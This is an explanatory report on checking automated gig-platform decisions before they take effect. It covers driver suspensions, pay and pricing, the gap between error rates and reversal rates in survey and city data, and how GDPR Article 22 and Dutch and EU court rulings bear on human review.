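# Checking automated platform decisions before they take effect: suspensions, pay and prices

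## What is a pre-execution check, and which platform decisions might need one?

A pre-execution check is a test or review that an automated decision must pass before it affects anyone. A second program or a member of staff can carry it out, and the platform can drop a mistaken decision before it does any harm. Online platforms use software to manage the people who work, shop and sell through them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes how companies like Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and dismiss people. Platform software can also block an account, hold back a payment or change a price, sometimes before anyone at the company has looked at the case.

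Moises Butron, a rideshare driver in Chicago, needed a working check of this kind. In late 2025 Butron gave Uber an updated driver's licence, and Uber flagged it as fraudulent and blocked the account. According to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026), the new licence lacked the middle initial shown on the old one because the initial does not appear on Butron's birth certificate. Butron said both licences were valid. Uber restored the account after the station's reporters sent it the papers.

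### The five stages of a decision

An automated decision about a person runs through five stages: data, score, decision, effect and appeal. In Butron's case the data were the new licence and, presumably, the details Uber already held from the old one. In other cases they are GPS traces, customer ratings, complaints or counts of cancelled trips. Problems can start at the data stage. Valorie Maloney, a driver from Wisconsin, lost access to Uber even though her licence, which carried her new married name, was valid. Knowles and Green (2026), in *Uber deactivation blunder*, reported on a driver whose temporary licence Uber had wrongly marked as fraudulent.

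Software then turns the data into a score, which may be a number or a yes-or-no flag. Platforms tend to keep the rules behind these scores secret, but a Dutch court case revealed one. According to TechCrunch's *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023), Uber's software compared the number of cancelled rides for which one driver had collected a fee with the number of rides the driver had performed over a given period. Too many paid cancellations in a short time triggered a fraud flag. The driver wanted to know the threshold. Uber argued that disclosing it would let drivers cheat up to just below it, and the judge agreed.

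A rule like that uses counts, which don't show the reasons behind them. Suppose two drivers each collect ten cancellation fees in a week and complete the same number of trips. One avoids passengers on purpose, while the other waits outside a busy station where passengers keep failing to turn up. Both have the same ratio of fees to trips, so the rule flags both. The flag on the honest driver is a false positive, a reported violation that didn't happen. A score may come from a fixed rule like this or from a model trained on past cases. A platform can also give the work to an AI agent, a language-model system that chooses and carries out steps with software tools, such as issuing a refund or closing an account.

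At the decision stage, the platform decides what to do about the flag. Uber told ABC7 Chicago that "detection systems" may flag a driver first, but that a human reviewer made the errors in these cases and that no driver loses access without a human review. Other decisions have had no human review. A decision is solely automated when a platform makes it with no meaningful human involvement. The trade publication PPC Land reported that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for this practice in August 2026 and that Uber has appealed.

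A decision takes effect when it reaches the person, as when Butron could no longer take trips. A suspension blocks an account temporarily and a deactivation closes it permanently, but news reports and platforms often use "deactivation" for both, so the word alone rarely shows which one a driver faced.

The last stage is the appeal, in which the person asks the platform to reconsider its decision. This can take years. Joe Covington, another of the Chicago drivers, had been trying to return since 2022, after Uber flagged vehicle inspection papers, and was still emailing the company a month or two before the station helped. Uber maintains that a document contained altered dates, which Covington denies, but it let Covington back because the ban dated from "previous policies". A platform's reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that it overturns. This can differ from the share of all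 decisions that are wrong, because it excludes decisions that were never appealed.

### Where the check sits

A pre-execution check happens after a decision is made but before it takes effect. By Uber's account, a human reviewer provided this check in Butron's case, but it failed. The conditions of the review therefore matter a good deal. Meaningful human intervention is review by a person who has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome.

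In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court considered whether an earlier Uber procedure met that standard. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, explains that fraud-detection software applied dozens of rules and two members of Uber's risk team then took the final step. The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the four drivers or otherwise heard their side. Uber also had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome. It had not shown that their work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court accepted that a person had really intervened in that case.

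Prior review happens before a decision takes effect, while later review happens afterwards, usually on appeal. Even if the same staff did both with the same evidence, the difference would be large, because a driver keeps earning during a prior review but has no income while waiting for an appeal. Prior review therefore depends on a hold, in which the platform delays the proposed action and leaves the person's account, pay or price unchanged. Platforms also use "hold" in nearly the opposite sense. The "temporary account holds" in Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2026*, which covers the United States, stop the driver from working, so this report treats them as suspensions.

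An audit examines past decisions, or the rule behind them, to find out whether the system errs too often or treats some group worse than others. After-the-fact monitoring tracks results as they come in so that staff notice when something looks odd. Both can lead to a better rule, but neither stops a decision that is about to suspend a particular driver. A circuit breaker comes closer to a pre-execution check. It halts a whole class of automated actions when their number or size becomes abnormal, which protects the people who would have been affected next but not those whose cases triggered it.

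The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, treats these as separate duties. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must oversee its systems and periodically evaluate their impact. Workers have rights to an explanation and to human review after a decision is made.

Companies' own descriptions can leave it unclear whether a person reviews a decision before it takes effect. In the European version of Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2025*, the company writes that staff collect information from drivers and determine whether a deactivation is warranted, which is prior review. In the matching passage of the US version, Uber promises human involvement "at every stage", but the only case reviews it mentions there are those that drivers request after losing access. Another example in the US version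 does include prior review. If a driver's position jumps across the city in ways that do not match real driving, the software may flag "GPS spoofing", the faking of a location to collect unearned money. Reviewers see what triggered the flag and decide whether to restrict the account. Even here, as Uber describes it, the company informs the driver and takes their evidence after the restriction. If a reviewer in Butron's case had asked about the missing initial, they could have had the answer before blocking anything.

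### Why platforms automate

The first reason is volume. Uber says its systems handle more than 1.5 million trips an hour. If a person spent one minute approving the price of each trip, the company would need at least 25,000 people working at all times.

Delay can also do harm in fraud cases. Uber's list includes stolen accounts, fake accounts and repeated abuse of vouchers, and an hour's delay gives whoever holds a stolen account another hour to use it. The company also argues that a model applies one standard to everybody, whereas individual judgement varies from case to case and is prone to bias. That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a uniform rule also applies its mistakes to everybody. If a missing initial is enough to raise a flag, the rule will flag every driver whose new licence drops one.

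Passenger safety is the best reason to act at once. Uber and Lyft block a driver's account while they investigate a safety report, according to Capital & Main's *Striking Back*. This is hard to object to when the report is true, since a drunk driver could otherwise keep carrying passengers while the complaint awaited review. Uber says on its deactivation principles page that many US states require it to remove a driver's access after a complaint of suspected impairment. It also acknowledges there that riders can report impairment by mistake, and describes systems for identifying customers who complain to try to get a refund, so that it can exclude their allegations from account decisions.

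### Why a later correction may not be enough

Acting first and investigating afterwards does little damage if the platform can correct its mistakes. A platform can easily reopen an account, but replacing the lost income is harder, and platforms do not always try. Cornell Wiley, a Lyft driver, told NBC Chicago that a false accusation of drunk driving led to a block of about a month and more than a thousand dollars in lost earnings. Lyft reinstated Wiley and said it did so as quickly as possible, but Wiley said the company paid nothing towards the loss.

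The sums are large compared with many drivers' and couriers' savings. Steve McDougall, a courier in Massachusetts who helps support a daughter and two parents with disabilities, earned about $900 a week from Uber Eats and DoorDash, according to The Star's *They were deactivated from delivering. Their finances were devastated* (2025). Four weeks without access would cost a courier with those earnings $3,600. Many of the platform workers Human Rights Watch (2025) surveyed said they could not cover a $400 emergency expense, which is less than half of McDougall's weekly earnings.

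After that, one loss can lead to another. NBC Chicago's *'Heartbreaking': Rideshare drivers say they were suddenly deactivated, left jobless* includes an interview with a Chicago-area driver, a single mother of four, who had no income after a sudden deactivation, lost her car to repossession and almost lost her house. If a platform reopens an account after a repossession, the driver no longer has that car to work with. Uber acknowledges in its Colorado policy that losing access "even temporarily, can be disruptive" (Uber, 2026).

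### Accounts, pay and prices

This report covers three kinds of automated action: suspending or closing accounts, changing or withholding pay, and setting prices. The European Union directive covers all three for workers, because its definition of an automated decision-making system includes decisions about accounts, earnings and the pricing of individual assignments. Customers and small sellers also lose accounts and face mistaken charges.

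Pay decisions range from the rate on the next job to a refusal to pay for work already done. The UK Human Rights Blog (2021) summarised a ruling on the ride-hailing company Ola that dealt with automated wage penalties, among other matters. For customers, dynamic pricing means that software changes prices based on demand, supply or data about the customer. In Uber's example, fares rise when a concert ends, some riders wait, more drivers come, and fares fall again. Uber says it does not use personal data to set an individual's price, although it may use such data to offer discounts.

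The table compares the three in broad terms.

| Action | Severity for one person | Reversibility | Number per day | Harm from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending or closing an account | High, because income or access stops at once | The account can reopen, but lost earnings and their consequences often remain | Few compared with trips or sales | Slight for a query about papers, grave if a passenger is in danger |
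| Changing or withholding pay | From cents on a trip to a week's wages | Good if the platform soon pays the difference, worse once rent is due | As many as there are jobs where software sets each rate; far fewer penalties | Slight for a deduction, serious for a job offer that must go out in seconds |
| Setting a price | Usually low per purchase, large across all customers | A refund repairs an overcharge, but not a trip the customer gave up | Millions on a large platform | High, because demand has moved on by the time a late price appears |

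A hold on a pay decision, as the term is used here, delays the deduction, so the worker still receives the money on time. If the platform instead froze the worker's earnings while it looked into a suspected fraud, the delay itself would harm the worker. Paying on time does carry the risk that a real fraudster takes the money and disappears.

Pricing errors are dangerous because they repeat. CBS News' *Chicago couple gets refund for packages they say Uber courier stole* also reported that a rideshare company, through an internal error, had been charging a $1.50 congestion fee after 10 p.m., when the fee no longer applied. Few riders would dispute such a small charge, so appeals are a poor way to find this kind of error. Checking the time before charging the fee would have stopped every late fee.

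### The forms a check can take

Four forms recur, and a platform can combine them:

- A fixed limit blocks any action beyond a set size, as when Uber caps surge prices during a major emergency.
- An automated second test looks for separate confirmation before the platform acts on a flag, for example by asking a driver suspected of lending out an account for a selfie to compare with the profile photo.
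- Notice with time to reply tells the person what the platform intends and leaves room for an answer; a New York City bill described in Work-Bites' *App Drivers Demand NYC Law Protecting Their Rights* proposed 14 days in less serious cases, so that drivers could contest a removal "before it happens".
- Human approval keeps the action waiting until staff agree to it, as in the procedure that WageIndicator's *March 2021* records, under which two members of Uber's risk team had to be unanimous before a deactivation.

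The number of decisions limits which checks are practical. Nobody can read millions of prices a day, so a price check has to consist mostly of limits and automated tests, with people reviewing the occasional case. Account closures are rare enough for a platform to give notice and require human approval, and severe enough to justify the expense. Pay decisions fall in between. A platform can test a new rate automatically and still send a proposed penalty to the worker, and then to a member of staff, before taking the money.

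## How often are workers suspended by mistake?

Nobody outside the platforms knows what share of their suspensions are mistakes. The companies hold the case files and seldom publish totals, so the public evidence is mainly worker surveys, with some city records, company statements and individual cases. In these sources, the share of removed workers whom a platform or city later cleared or reinstated ranges from about 2% to 90%. Much of that range arises because the sources cover different workers and count different outcomes as successes.

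A suspension is a mistake if the worker did not do what the platform alleged, or was not responsible for it. Surveys cannot check this, so they usually ask whether the platform later reversed the suspension. But platforms can also reverse correct suspensions and uphold mistaken ones.

### Surveys in Texas and California

The survey in Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) comes closest to giving an error rate. Between December 2022 and March 2023, it covered 127 people in Texas who had worked for a ride-hailing or delivery app for at least a month. A platform worker hired in each of Austin, Dallas and Houston distributed the questionnaire through social media and flyers, and respondents received a $15 gift card. Forty of the 127 had lost access to an app at least once, and nearly half of those 40 said the company eventually found no wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign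 of a high error rate.

Nearly half of 40 workers is at most 19 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. Human Rights Watch warns against generalising from it. Flyers in restaurants where couriers collect food are more likely to reach people who got their accounts back than people who left the work for good, which would inflate the share of workers who were cleared. But counting only cleared workers as mistakes would understate the error rate, because it leaves out workers whom the platform wrongly removed and never cleared.

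A larger survey, Rideshare Drivers United's *Fired by An App* (2023), covers 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California. The drivers' group ran it online with the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights organisation, from April to July 2022, in English, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. Two-thirds of respondents had lost access to Uber, Lyft or both at some point, temporarily or permanently. Among deactivated drivers, 10% at each company had appealed successfully. Others presumably returned without appealing, because many suspensions were temporary. The survey didn't measure how many deactivations were mistaken.

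The group recruited respondents from its members and their networks, and through community organisations and Facebook advertisements. It acknowledges that some drivers may have taken part in order to document a deactivation, which would inflate the two-thirds figure. Lyft objected in a statement in The Root that the report did not reflect most drivers' experience. The two surveys are also not fully independent, because Rideshare Drivers United recruited the Texas respondents too. The organisation has a stake in the subject, as it sued Uber in April 2026 over deactivations without appeal, according to Wallace (2026), in *USA*.

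Other surveys have similar limits. WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* cites a 2023 survey of 900 current drivers, 40% of whom said they had been deactivated in the previous year. Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* draws on a survey of 727 drivers across the United States, all of whom had lost access in the past five years. That sample can show what deactivation is like but not how common it is, because it leaves out drivers who kept their accounts.

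### Conflicting figures from New York and Chicago

In October 2025, the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights organisation, published an analysis of responses that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance had collected from 341 deactivated drivers in New York. Of the 154 who had appealed to Uber, 95% were still locked out, as were 98% of the 86 who had appealed to Lyft (Wishnia, *NYC App-Based Drivers*). However, the Independent Drivers Guild, a rival organisation that Uber partly funds, told Khafagy that it had won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened (*New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*, 2025).

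Both figures could be accurate, because a campaign against unfair deactivation is likely to attract drivers who are still locked out, while the guild counts the cases it took on. A guild spokesperson told Wishnia that many "permanent" deactivations follow a late vehicle inspection or missing paperwork, and end once the driver fixes the problem. The guild's total includes drivers who return this way, even though Uber may have made no mistake. Uber could not confirm the 4,000 and said it might include old cases.

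City records do not depend on who answers a survey. When one ride-hailing company deactivates a driver in Chicago, the city suspends the driver's chauffeur licence, which bars them from every ride-hailing app. NBC Chicago reported that 20,659 drivers lost their licences this way from 2019 to 2024 and that 3.7% got them back. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) found little change in newer city data covering more than 30,000 drivers. POWER Orlando's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026) gives the updated share as about 3.5% for January 2019 to July 2026.

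Such a low rate could mean that the companies are nearly always right, or that few wrongly removed drivers get reinstated, and the records do not show which. They also include 4,131 removals under a catch-all category for public safety concerns that the rules do not otherwise list, so an outsider cannot tell what those drivers were accused of.

There is some evidence that wrongly suspended drivers stay suspended. After reporters at ABC7 Chicago sent Uber several more cases in 2026, the company reinstated most of the drivers. This suggests that at least some refusals to reinstate drivers are reversed when Uber reviews them again. The reporters worked from complaints they had received, so we can't infer much about the overall rate from these cases.

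### What causes mistaken suspensions

Face-recognition checks are meant to stop account sharing, in which one person passes a platform's checks and then lets someone else do the work. Software compares a worker's selfie with the profile photo and reports a mismatch if the similarity score falls below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more impostors but also rejects more genuine workers. If the software is less accurate on some groups' faces, the same threshold will reject those groups more often.

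Frequent checks increase the risk. Suppose the software wrongly rejects a genuine worker once in every 1,000 checks, with each check independent of the others. A courier who takes three selfies a day for 250 days then has a 53% chance of being wrongly rejected at least once. In practice the errors may cluster, so that most couriers are never wrongly rejected and a few are wrongly rejected repeatedly.

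Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, began delivering for Uber Eats in 2019 and was removed from the app in 2021. Uber cited "continued mismatches" between selfies and the profile photo. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, and the App Drivers and Couriers Union supported a discrimination claim. Uber settled in 2024 with a payment to Manjang, so no tribunal ruled on whether the software had failed because of the courier's race. Uber denied that automated face verification had caused the loss of access and said its process included human review. *Gig workers pay a human price for being managed by algorithms* (Brancaccio and Conlon, 2021) had already covered a report by the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange on racially biased face recognition and wrongful terminations.

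Customer complaints are a much more common reason in the surveys. Among the California drivers who could name an explanation for their deactivation, 42% said the company had cited a complaint. In the New York survey, the figures were 37% at Uber and 43% at Lyft. The platform often has little evidence beyond two conflicting accounts. One California driver on a shared ride could not stop right outside a passenger's door. The passenger left angry, and the driver then received a notice of deactivation for driving under the influence. Another passenger, who was still in the car, promised a good review as evidence, but the driver still lost access for 36 hours.

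Some complaints may be retaliation. Half of the drivers who told Rideshare Drivers United about racial discrimination by customers said the customer had then complained about them. A driver in San Jose, whom the report calls Mr. Chen, was accused of blackmail after he returned a phone that a customer had left in the car. He offered dashcam footage and messages, but the company denied his appeal. These accounts come from the drivers, and the survey could not include the customers' side.

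In Chicago, a single disputed complaint can also get a driver removed from more than one platform. Ceresa Cohran, the single mother of four whose car was repossessed, took three weeks to find out that Uber had removed her over an allegation that she spat on a passenger, which she denies. She switched to Lyft, which deactivated her two weeks later and wrote that it had no information about the incident. NBC Chicago attributes the second removal to the city's licence rule. Cohran later settled with Uber and can drive for it again.

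Workers can be penalized for problems they didn't cause, even when their ratings and performance scores are calculated correctly. A Houston driver for Amazon Flex, Amazon's delivery app, told Human Rights Watch that a warehouse had been running an hour late and that one address had been inaccessible. After these problems, Amazon lowered the driver's standing from "Fair" to "At-Risk", the level at which drivers can lose their accounts. Low customer ratings probably explain only a minority of removals. Among California drivers who knew why they had been removed, one in ten cited low ratings, and in New York 74% of the drivers Uber had removed had a rating of at least 4.8 out of 5.

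Sometimes the platform's count is wrong. Shipt, a grocery delivery company, told a worker in Austin whom Human Rights Watch calls Sandra C. that more than 10% of her deliveries were late. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60. Taking the online course that Shipt required seemed easier than appealing, so she took it, but Shipt then suspended her for not completing it. She had to take it twice more before the company restored her account.

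Fraud flags are often based on behaviour that also has an innocent explanation. Gregory Hardin told Walk-Morris that Uber flagged his account because he had logged in from a new iPhone, and deactivated it two weeks after he bought the phone. A new device can suggest a stolen or shared account, but honest drivers also replace their phones. Location data can also help workers dispute an accusation. When the delivery company Favor accused a Texas courier of not completing a delivery, the courier sent photographs and location records and got the account back after a week.

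Document checks produced the licence errors in Chicago. Such mistakes should be among the easiest to correct, because the issuing authority can confirm the document. But the driver with the temporary licence in Knowles and Green's report called Uber about eight times and lost an appeal before reporters intervened.

### Who loses access more often, and for how long

Among the California respondents, 69% of drivers of colour had lost access at some point, compared with 57% of white drivers. The figure was 70% for drivers born outside the United States and 60% for those born there. Rates differed more by language, from 61% of fluent English speakers to 78% of those with limited English and 86% of those who spoke none. The last group was only 3% of the sample, or about 24 people.

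These gaps concern all removals, not only mistaken ones. They could reflect prejudiced complaints, but also differences in hours worked, which the report does not adjust for. A driver who carries more passengers has more chances to receive a complaint. The report plausibly suggests that language matters because a driver who struggles with written English will find it harder to understand and answer an allegation. In the New York survey, 95% of respondents identified as people of colour, but this cannot show a disparity because the survey included no drivers who had kept their accounts.

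Uber says it resolves 99% of appeals within three days, according to WageIndicator. Steve McDougall, the Massachusetts courier, waited several months. Uber's figure could still be accurate, because a quick refusal also resolves an appeal. The driver with the temporary licence was told to expect an answer within 24 to 72 hours, received a refusal and went about three months without access.

The documented suspensions lasted 36 hours for the shared-ride complaint, six days for Sandra C., a week for the Favor courier and months for others. There is no published average. Sandra C. estimated that she lost hundreds of dollars. McDougall worked overtime on an app he had left and still made only 70% of his previous income. Compensation seems to depend on the case. Uber paid the driver with the temporary licence an estimated three months' earnings after reporters asked about the case. Lyft, by Cornell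 Wiley's account, paid nothing for the month of work lost to a false accusation.

The losses can be severe for people who depend on one app. In the California survey, 18% of deactivated drivers said they had lost their car as a result, and 12% said they had lost their home. Those shares include drivers whom the companies removed for good reason, so they reflect the harm from deactivation in general. In the New York survey, 88% of respondents had bought a car for the job, and one said they had lost $30,000 on a vehicle and their daughter had to leave college.

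### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A reversal rate covers only the people who appeal, and many wronged workers never do. In the California survey, 40% of deactivated Uber drivers said the company had not given them enough information about how to appeal. Over a third of deactivated workers in Texas could not work out how to appeal. Others, like Sandra C., decide an appeal is not worth the trouble.

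Appeals can also produce the wrong result, since a platform may reject a truthful worker who has no evidence or reinstate a dishonest one who argues well. Platforms sometimes reinstate a worker without admitting any mistake, as Uber did with Joe Covington.

Take two invented platforms that each suspend 1,000 workers:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mistaken suspensions | 300 | 20 |
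| **Error rate** | **30%** | **2%** |
| Appeals from wrongly suspended workers | 60 | 16 |
| Appeals from rightly suspended workers | 40 | 14 |
| Wrongly suspended workers reinstated | 9 | 14 |
| Rightly suspended workers reinstated | 1 | 1 |
| **Reversal rate** | **10 of 100, or 10%** | **15 of 30, or 50%** |

Platform A makes 15 times as many mistakes as Platform B, although its lower reversal rate makes it look more accurate. It also leaves 291 innocent workers without their accounts, compared with six on Platform B. A low reversal rate can therefore result from accurate suspensions or from a poor appeals process.

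The relationship can be written as a formula. Let *e* be the error rate. Let *a* be the share of wrongly suspended workers who appeal and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed, and let *b* and *t* be the same two shares for rightly suspended workers. Then:

reversal rate = [*e* × *a* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *b* × *t*] ÷ [*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*]

Nobody can work out *e* from the reversal rate alone, because the calculation also requires the other four numbers. A platform could count how many people appeal and how many succeed, but it would still have to find out which of them it suspended by mistake.

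### The platforms' account

Uber and Lyft say that they remove few drivers and usually have good reason. Uber says it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, mostly over fraud and safety incidents. Wishnia estimated this to be about 1,500 people. Straight Arrow's *Ride-share rivals unite to fight new law protecting drivers* reported that Uber again called permanent removals rare in its lawsuit against a New York City law on deactivation. Uber put the number of drivers removed in the city since July 2019 at more than 12,000, according to Quartz (2026).

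If 2% of drivers permanently lost access every six months, about 17% would lose it within four and a half years, the average time that deactivated Uber drivers in the California survey had worked for the company. The 2% figure also excludes temporary suspensions, which the surveys suggest are common.

Many removals have nothing to do with behaviour on the app. According to Bienasz, Uber's website lists problems with background checks as the most common reason that drivers cannot use their accounts. Capital & Main reported that the company removed 80,000 drivers after annual checks in the period covered by its 2019–2020 safety report. Such screening can keep dangerous people off the road, but the total does not show how often a check attached the wrong record to a driver.

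Besides promising human review, Uber says it gives drivers several warnings before permanently deactivating their accounts, unless there is a serious emergency or safety threat, according to The Root. Since June 2025 it has posted a notice in the app when a rider complains, so that the driver can respond. The notice leaves out details that might identify the rider, which protects people who report harassment but makes a false report harder to rebut.

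Lyft argues that it has no interest in removing good drivers because "unnecessary deactivations" hurt its business. This is partly right, since each removal leaves one fewer driver to carry passengers. But the incentive is weaker where new drivers are easy to find. There, losing an honest driver may cost the company little, while keeping a dangerous one could lead to an assault and a lawsuit. A company that considers only its own costs could therefore reasonably accept many mistaken suspensions.

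The companies' safety argument has influenced a court. In July 2026 a federal judge blocked the New York law before it took effect, finding that it would probably help only a narrow class of drivers, according to *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing* (Wiessner, 2026). Neither that finding nor the companies' published totals show what share of removals were wrong.

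### The range, and what would narrow it

The evidence is consistent with an error rate anywhere from a few per cent of suspensions to about half, but neither end is a firm limit. Chicago's 3.5% may include drivers who returned after correcting a real problem, and it excludes drivers suspended by mistake who never returned. The Texas figure comes from too few people, recruited in too particular a way, to be treated as an upper limit. If about 1,500 New York drivers lost access permanently in six months, roughly 50 to 750 of them lost it by mistake. Mistaken temporary suspensions would add to that number.

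The rate probably also varies with the reason for the suspension. A platform can verify whether a licence is forged, but it often can't verify what was said in a private conversation in a car. An average across all suspensions could hide the difference between a check that works well and one that fails half the time.

A platform could narrow the range fairly cheaply by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of 400 suspensions, including those that nobody appealed. For each case, the reviewers would see the full file and the worker's reply. The sample would estimate the overall error rate to within about five percentage points. Equally precise figures for each of the five causes would take about 2,000 cases.

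Platforms could also publish the number of flags, suspensions, appeals and reversals for each cause, listing temporary and permanent removals separately. They would need to distinguish reversals that corrected a mistake from those made because a worker renewed a document or the platform changed its policy. The time each worker spent without access would show how much the mistakes harmed them. Some complaints would still rest on two conflicting accounts, and reviewers should record those cases as undetermined instead of counting the suspensions as correct.

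## When does the GDPR require a human before a decision takes effect?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 requires a person to make a decision before it takes effect if it would otherwise be solely automated and would seriously affect someone, unless an exception applies. If the platform can rely on a contract or on consent, software may act at once, and human review can wait until the affected person asks for it. European courts and regulators have spent several years working out which of these rules applies when a platform blocks a driver.

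### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that this is a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody invokes it. A platform therefore has to work out whether the prohibition applies before it starts using the software, rather than wait for a driver to object.

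The EU's data protection authorities explained the word "solely" in joint guidelines, last revised in 2018. The guidelines require meaningful human intervention, so a company cannot avoid the prohibition by having staff routinely apply the software's output. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on a draft that goes slightly further. According to PPC Land, the draft says reviewers should use their power to overrule the software when a case warrants it. Outsiders would find this difficult to verify, because a reviewer who never overrules the software may be careless or may be receiving accurate flags.

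A decision has a legal effect when it changes someone's rights, for instance by ending a contract or cutting a payment due under one. The phrase "similarly significantly affects" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. Under the guidelines, it also matters how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes the person from something important. Closing the account of a driver who lives on earnings from the app easily qualifies. A block of a few hours is harder to classify, and a Dutch court and the Dutch regulator have reached different conclusions about temporary blocks.

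Article 22 protects individuals, so a self-employed courier or a sole trader can rely on it, but a limited company that sells through a marketplace generally can't.

### The exceptions, and what they do to the timing

Paragraph 2 allows a solely automated decision that is "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Under the guidelines' narrow interpretation, automation is not necessary if the company has an effective and less intrusive way to achieve the same goal. In one of their examples, an employer may need software to sift an exceptional number of applicants. A platform could make a similar argument for matching passengers with drivers in seconds, but it would be harder to justify automatically removing a driver for low ratings, because ratings build up over weeks and leave time for a person to review them.

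The paragraph also allows decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided that the law protects the people affected. The preamble gives monitoring fraud and tax evasion as examples. But a platform's own interest in catching fraudsters is not enough without a law that permits the decision.

The remaining exception is explicit consent. Consent is valid under the GDPR only if it is freely given, and a courier who has to tap "agree" to keep working has little freedom to refuse.

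Article 22(4) further limits automated decisions based on sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. If software suspends a courier because a selfie does not match the profile photo, a platform relying on the contract exception also needs the courier's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, paragraph 3 obliges the company to provide safeguards. These include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. The timing of human involvement therefore varies as follows:

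| Kind of decision | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A person really decides, with help from software | The human decision itself | Ordinary data rights, such as access to the file |
| Solely automated, with a minor effect | No human needed | Ordinary data rights |
| Solely automated, with a serious effect and no exception | A human must decide, or the platform breaks the law | Later review does not cure the breach |
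| Solely automated, under the contract or consent exception | No human needed | Human intervention, a chance to reply and a way to contest the decision |
| Solely automated, under an authorising law | Whatever that law provides | Whatever that law provides |

Paragraph 3 does not specify when the human intervention must happen. A platform may offer it before the decision takes effect, but the text does not require the platform to keep the account open in the meantime. Article 12 requires companies to answer requests of this kind without undue delay and within a month, which they can extend by two months for complex cases. A month is a long time for someone with no other income. Many people would not know to ask, either. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

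### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and gives banks that score. After a bank refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weighting of the data secret. It argued that it made no decisions, because the bank had refused the loan.

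In case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were worried that if only the bank's last step counted, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank would not know enough to give one.

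Some platforms buy identity checks or background reports from other companies. If a platform closes accounts almost automatically after a bad report, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the company that produced the report may be making the decision, and that Article 22 binds it too. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a fraud score and a reviewer inside the same company, because the driver can challenge that company's final decision directly and the gap that concerned the judges does not arise. The ruling still makes it riskier for a platform to rely on a reviewer who follows the score in nearly every case.

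In February 2025, the court ruled in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on what a person can learn about such a score. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found the customer's credit too weak. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to the customer's data. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not, because few people could understand it.

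For a driver flagged over cancellation fees, such an explanation might be "with four fewer paid cancellations, the software would not have flagged you". This would nearly reveal the threshold that a Dutch judge allowed Uber to keep secret in 2023. Under the later ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the driver's interest in access. National law can't rule out access in every case involving a trade secret.

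The explanation comes after the decision, so it doesn't prevent a wrongful suspension. But a driver who learns which data triggered a flag can correct errors in that data, and the court linked the right to an explanation with the right to contest a decision under Article 22.

Authorities in other countries have applied Article 22 to similar systems. PPC Land lists an Austrian decision of September 2025 against automated credit indicators and a Berlin judgment of August 2026, which upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

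### The Amsterdam judgments

Drivers for Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, sued both companies in Amsterdam, and the district court ruled in March 2021. Uber had closed the accounts of four of the drivers over alleged fraud. These drivers argued that software had made the decision, while Uber cited its two-person review. The court agreed with Uber that the permanent closures were not solely automated.

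The court reasoned differently about temporary blocks. Uber's software had imposed these after a fraud signal with no person involved, so they were solely automated. The court still held that they fell outside Article 22 because they had no lasting or permanent effect, and so did not affect drivers seriously enough.

That reasoning is hard to apply because the platform has to know at the start of a block whether a human must decide, but how long the block lasts is known only once it has ended. If a block lasts until an employee reviews the case, its length depends on the queue. Two drivers could be blocked by the same rule on the same day, and the law could require a human decision for only one of them because a reviewer reached the other's case three weeks earlier. A platform could avoid this by setting a short maximum length for blocks, after which the software restores access unless a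 person has decided otherwise.

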